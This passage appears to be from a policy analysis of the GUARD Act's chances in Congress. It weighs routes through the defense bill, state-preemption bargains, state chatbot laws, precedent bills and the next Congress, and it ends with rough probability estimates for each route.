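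The STOP CSAM Act, Hawley's other bill, would let victims sue online services that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promote child sexual exploitation or host images of it. Victims could recover their actual losses or a fixed $300,000, plus legal fees, according to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026), a digest from the online community anoni.net. The GUARD Act gives users no right to sue. But the STOP CSAM Act would not keep a 15-year-old off a companion app, and families could not use it to sue over a chatbot that pushed their child toward suicide unless sexual exploitation was also involved.

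No other child-safety measure is publicly known to be in the manager's amendment. Published accounts don't mention the GUARD Act, but they don't list everything in the amendment. Hawley publicized the inclusion of one of his other bills and would have had good reason to do the same for the GUARD Act, so it is very probably not in the amendment.

As of 5 December, the two chambers had not published the version they agreed on. The STOP CSAM Act's right to sue is in the Senate amendment but not in the bill that the House passed in July. It could still be dropped, even though more than 100 organizations wrote to congressional leaders at the end of October asking them to keep the measure. No public report shows that the GUARD Act has a place in the Senate amendment or a similar campaign behind it in these negotiations.

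To get the GUARD Act into the defense bill, Hawley would have to persuade the leaders of the two Armed Services committees, who normally settle the final text. They usually consult the chairs of other committees with jurisdiction over a provision. In the House, those are Jim Jordan and Brett Guthrie, neither of whom has publicly backed the act. Once the negotiators release their text, both chambers usually vote on it without changes, since an amendment in one chamber would send the whole bill back to the other. Mullin expected the vote in the week of 7 December, so Hawley has a few days at most.

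This year's defense bill is also less dependable than usual. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* reports that the Senate version stalled in July. Eight days later, the House passed its own version by only 216–212. House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act before sending the bill to the Senate, which gave Democrats there another reason to resist. Attaching the GUARD Act to this bill would tie it to disputes over the Iran war and voter ID.

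EFF objects that putting the STOP CSAM Act in a defense bill would sharply limit debate, and the same objection would apply to the GUARD Act. The Judiciary Committee never voted separately on the GUARD Act's age checks, and neither chamber would do so if the act were folded into a defense bill.

### The bargain over state laws

The GUARD Act could become law as part of a larger AI bill that also preempts state AI laws, although its supporters did not ask for preemption. The White House, many Republicans and much of the technology industry want preemption so that companies face one set of rules, but they have struggled to pass it on its own. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a compromise on the moratorium with Cruz, but she withdrew, arguing that Congress should not stop states from protecting people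 before it had passed federal protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act. Republicans tried again that autumn, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but that year's defense bill became law without the provision.

So supporters of preemption began offering child-safety laws in return for it. In June 2026 the White House was negotiating with senators over a three-year block on state AI regulation, according to Axios reporting relayed in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). In exchange, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on AI-generated likenesses, and federal age verification. Blackburn was leading work on the text, and free-speech groups objected.

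The reported offer doesn't mention the GUARD Act, and "age verification" might mean checks by app stores or pornography sites rather than chatbots. But Blackburn cosponsors the GUARD Act, and the Daily Signal reported in April that it was a critical part of her broad AI bill, which makes her the act's most useful ally in these talks. The White House may not have agreed to include it, though, and Blackburn could drop it to win votes.

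Cruz blocked one of the other parts, the NO FAKES Act, in September. He did so even though he wants preemption, so he evidently wasn't willing to accept everything Blackburn wanted in exchange for it.

Combining preemption with the GUARD Act would also create a conflict within the package, because the GUARD Act leaves more protective state laws in force. Suppose Congress passed the bill together with a three-year block on state AI laws that had no exceptions, and New York's ban on companion chatbots for minors had become law. A 15-year-old in New York would still be barred from companion apps, but the state's attorney general could no longer seek fines under the state law, only the injunctions that the federal bill allows. The block would also suspend Washington State's rule on prolonged emotional relationships between chatbots and minors.

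An exception for children's safety would remove most of this conflict. In his December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding lawful state protections for children. It is unclear from the reported terms of the June offer whether that exception survived. The exception may be the most important detail of the bargain for the GUARD Act's supporters, because without it they could win a federal ban but lose some of the people best placed to enforce the ban.

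By September the most prominent Senate talks had moved to the most advanced AI models. Senators John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill that would require developers to design these models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relayed a Reuters report based partly on two Senate aides. The senators had not published any text.

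The draft's reported terms don't cover minors or companion chatbots. A small company that builds a role-play app on someone else's model would probably fall outside the draft. This is discouraging for Hawley, because Thune was putting his own effort into a bill without the GUARD Act. Still, the negotiators would need 60 votes, and Hawley, Blumenthal and their cosponsors could ask for child-safety provisions in return for theirs. Cruz has so far kept AI and child safety separate. He canceled a committee meeting on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child-safety legislation.

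Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that also pairs federal AI rules with three years of preemption. The two chambers therefore have some common ground on how long preemption might last, but they would still have to agree on what the states get in return.

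A package limited to children's safety would avoid the fight over AI in general, but the House and Senate are still split over the duty of care for social media companies (Roll Call, *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide*, 2026). The GUARD Act could be part of a compromise because it would give the Senate a tougher rule on chatbots, but negotiators would first have to resolve the social media dispute, which the bill can't settle.

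### What do Trump and Johnson want?

Neither the president nor the Speaker is known to have taken a position on the GUARD Act, but both have made general statements unfriendly to AI regulation. Johnson said on CNN in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with overly burdensome rules, Solender reported. Trump wrote the next day that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX".

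Both were responding to a wave of warnings about extreme risks from advanced AI, so their words are weak evidence of their views on teenagers and companion apps. The June offer is better evidence of the president's position, because it shows that his staff were willing to accept online safety laws and age checks if they got preemption. A larger bill containing the GUARD Act could therefore suit Trump, while the GUARD Act alone would give him less of what he wants because it would leave stricter state laws in place.

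Johnson let the House vote in June on the KIDS Act, which includes modest chatbot rules, so he doesn't oppose all regulation of chatbots. A complete ban for minors with mandatory age checks goes much further and revives the kind of free-speech dispute that made him hesitate over the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024.

### Pressure from the states

Some states have already passed important chatbot laws without waiting for Congress. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills, but most state bills fail, so these will produce far fewer laws. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January. It requires companies to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks, and it lets injured users sue. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes states as filling a vacuum that Congress left.

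More state laws make a federal deal more valuable to companies, which would otherwise have to build and test different versions of a product for different states. That could help Hawley, because companies that want preemption badly enough may accept a companion ban to get it. But each new state law also gives everyone else more to lose from preemption. State attorneys general, who objected to an earlier version of the House package, have one more law to defend.

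Companies can also try to shape state laws. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), an investigation for NPR, reports that technology companies are trying to write the rules so that they exempt some of their key products. If companies can win exemptions state by state, they have less need to make concessions in Congress in exchange for preemption.

State action could also make the problem seem less urgent to Congress. A senator from a state that keeps minors off companion apps can tell parents there that state law already protects their children. The GUARD Act would then matter mainly to families in states that have not acted, whose senators may also be the least interested in new rules.

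### Three earlier bills

Three recent bills on online harm each won overwhelming or unanimous support in the Senate. Only one of them became law.

| Bill | Senate | House | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kids Online Safety Act | Passed 91–3 on 30 July 2024, in a package with a children's privacy bill | A committee approved a changed version in September 2024; no floor vote | Expired on 3 January 2025 |
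| Take It Down Act | Passed by unanimous consent on 13 February 2025 | Passed 409–2 on 28 April 2025 | Signed on 19 May 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Passed by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026 | Not taken up as of 17 November 2026 | Expires on 3 January 2027 unless the House acts |

Large technology companies fought the Kids Online Safety Act, and House Republican leaders worried that it would lead platforms to remove lawful speech. The Senate voted on the bill with five months left in that Congress, which was too little time to settle those objections.

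The Take It Down Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It was narrower, and Meta and other large platforms supported it. Melania Trump campaigned for it, and the president promised in a speech to Congress that he would sign it. Free-speech groups objected to this bill too, but House leaders had little reason to let their objections stop it.

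The DEFIANCE Act suggests that a narrow scope is not enough to get a bill through Congress. It would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves, a subject very close to the Take It Down Act's, and no senator objected to it. Ten months later the House had still not taken it up. Mollenkamp reported that Paris Hilton and other advocates were at the Capitol on 17 November asking the House to act. The Take It Down Act had White House support strong enough to move the House, and the other two bills did not. Industry support probably helped too, though three bills are too few to separate the two causes.

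On this comparison, the GUARD Act is in a weak position. Unlike the other three, it has not passed the Senate. Trade groups oppose it, and it raises free-speech questions at least as serious as those about the Kids Online Safety Act. Parents campaign effectively for it, but they also did so for the Kids Online Safety Act. Trump has made no known promise to Hawley to sign it.

The Take It Down Act also failed once before it became law, which is the most encouraging part of this history for Hawley. It passed the Senate in December 2024, and leaders included it in a year-end spending deal. The deal collapsed, and the bill expired with that Congress. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it in January 2025, and it was law by May. Its supporters had already drafted the bill and persuaded colleagues to back it, and the new Congress had time to pass it.

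### The next Congress

Hawley could file the amended text of S. 3062 in January and skip the rewriting that preceded the April vote. The bill would still have to start again at referral, and the first time it took six months to get from referral to a committee vote. A bill that 22 senators have already approved could move faster, but only if the next chair of the Judiciary Committee wants it to.

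Most of the bill's main sponsors will still be in the Senate in the next Congress. The terms of Hawley, Blumenthal, Britt and Murphy all run until at least January 2029. Durbin, the committee's senior Democrat and Hawley's partner on the STOP CSAM Act and a new bill against forced arbitration, is retiring. Sheldon Whitehouse, next in seniority among the committee's Democrats, is also a cosponsor, so the bill should still have a senior ally. Thom Tillis, who voted for the bill in committee by proxy, is also retiring. Blackburn's future matters more to the broader bargain. She ran for governor of Tennessee this year and would have to leave the Senate to take that office.

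The House could change much more. Smith (2026) calls the November elections a "blue wave" in the Lawfare article *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Republicans had only a narrow majority, so a Democratic gain on that scale almost certainly gives Democrats control of the House in January. Johnson would then no longer decide what reaches the floor, and Jordan and Guthrie would no longer chair the committees that now matter most to the bill. Blake Moore, its House sponsor, would be in the minority, and the bill would probably need a Democrat to lead it. Angie Craig, one of its Democratic cosponsors, won't be able to do so because she gave up her House seat to run for the Senate.

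It is unclear whether a Democratic House would be more likely to pass the bill. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, insisted that the KIDS Act leave stronger state laws in place, which the GUARD Act already does. Solender reported that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if his party wins the House. Such a committee would give bills like this one more attention. But Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee opposed age checks for pornography sites in August, and Alex Padilla voted for the GUARD Act despite doubts about its age checks. House Democrats may prefer the Senate bills that regulate AI companions without excluding all minors.

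Smith, an analyst, predicts that the midterms will not end the patchwork of state AI laws but could bring a federal standard. The prediction is a judgment about AI policy in general, with no model or probability for any bill. If Congress takes up a federal standard, the GUARD Act's supporters could try to attach their bill to it. But the standard would also compete with the GUARD Act for Congress's attention, and it could pass with weaker rules for chatbots or none.

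A bill passed by a Democratic House would still need 60 votes in the Senate, whichever party held the majority there, and would then go to Trump for his signature. It would therefore need support from both parties, which fits how Hawley and Blumenthal have built support for it so far.

### Which route is most likely?

There appears to be no published forecast of the bill's chances. As a very rough guide, the previous Congress enacted fewer than 300 of more than 15,000 bills, or under 2 percent. That figure understates the chances of a typical bill with unanimous committee approval, and it leaves out bills that become law as part of other bills. It also doesn't account for this bill having only four weeks left, so the remaining steps are a better guide to its chances.

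The routes rank roughly as follows. The percentages are rough judgments from the evidence above, not the output of a model:

1. **Reintroduction in the next Congress, perhaps 15 percent by January 2029.** Time is the main advantage. The text, the sponsors and the parents' campaign already exist, and a bargain over preemption could supply the White House support that the bill now lacks. The version that passed might well let older teenagers use companions with a parent's consent, because that would bring it closer to Cruz's bill and make it easier to defend in court. If only a bill with the full ban for under-18s counts as success, the chance is lower, perhaps 5 to 10 percent.
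2. **The defense bill, about 1 percent.** It is the only large bill known to be close to a vote in both chambers, and its final text was still secret on 5 December. Most of this small chance comes from the possibility that the GUARD Act is already in that text without anyone having reported it.
3. **A broad AI or child-safety package this month, under 1 percent.** The bargain makes political sense, but Congress would have to settle preemption and the duty of care and then vote, all before 3 January. If leaders do reach a sudden deal, the June terms suggest that the Kids Online Safety Act would come first.
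4. **Passage on its own this month, well under 1 percent.** One senator could force Thune to spend a week on it, and the House would then have to pass a strict bill that its leaders have ignored since April. A public request from Trump for a vote would change this estimate more than any other single event.
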